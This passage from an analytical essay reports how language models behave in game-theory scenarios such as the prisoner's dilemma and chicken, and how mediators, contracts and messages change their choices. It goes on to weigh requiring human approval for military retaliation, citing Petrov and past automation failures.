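A low score doesn't necessarily mean a model reasoned badly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 18% in the prisoner's dilemma and 85% in the stag hunt, which is roughly how a self-interested player would score if it expected its opponent to cooperate. The wording also affected scores. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories lowered scores in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from a prisoner's dilemma and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium move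 91% of the time.

The researchers then added one of five arrangements to the instructions of six models. All five raised the average rate from its initial 62%. A trusted mediator, who privately recommends a move to each side, raised it by 31 points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In chicken, however, the share of games that ended in a crash rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages.

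This difference makes sense because a believable promise of restraint helps in a stag hunt, but in chicken it gives the other player a reason to drive straight on. If both players receive such a promise and act on it, they crash. A hotline message such as "our ships will give way" could therefore be dangerous if both sides send it at once and neither says whose turn it is to pass. Messages made war less common in Chupilkin's experiment, but its payoffs followed the prisoner's dilemma rather than chicken.

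The mediator's success is harder to carry over to rival states. In a single prisoner's dilemma, attacking is the better choice whatever a mediator recommends. A model that follows a recommendation to cooperate is therefore being obedient or considerate, and a rival state could train its own model not to behave that way. The models were also told that they could trust the mediator, but the United States and China would have to find a mediator they both trust.

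### What a human decision adds

Requiring a person to approve an attack should also reduce e, if that person can recognise a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. But Fujimoto and Benz point out that Petrov departed from procedure, and they ask whether a military AI system would allow that kind of disobedience.

Critics of the requirement argue that it may add delay without adding judgement. Horowitz gives two examples of people wrongly deferring to machines. In 2003, false confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led to fatal attacks on friendly aircraft. In 2009, the pilots of an Air France flight trusted the autopilot over their own training, and the plane crashed.

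In the repeated game, how long peace lasts depends heavily on how well officers review alarms. Suppose the machines produce a false alarm that would lead to retaliation in 20% of periods. If officers reject nine in ten of these false alarms, e falls to 0.02 and peace lasts 50 periods on average. If they reject only one in ten, e is 0.18 and peace lasts fewer than six periods on average. Officers who rejected half of all alarms at random, whether real or false, would do no better than the state that believed half of all excuses, because they would make peace last longer but also weaken the threat that supports it.

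Delay can be useful, however. Even an officer with no special insight slows the decision, which gives a second sensor time to report or a rival time to call. When a missile is seconds from a ship, nothing useful is likely to arrive in time, and the critics are probably right about such cases. They are much less persuasive about retaliation against another country, especially for a state whose forces would survive a first strike.

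A state can also maintain "human control" with very few people involved. Horowitz suggests that authoritarian leaders, who often distrust their own officers, may use algorithms to reduce the number of people between themselves and a launch. A leader who decided alone, based on a machine's warning, would still satisfy the 2024 statement, but nobody in Petrov's position would be left to question the warning.
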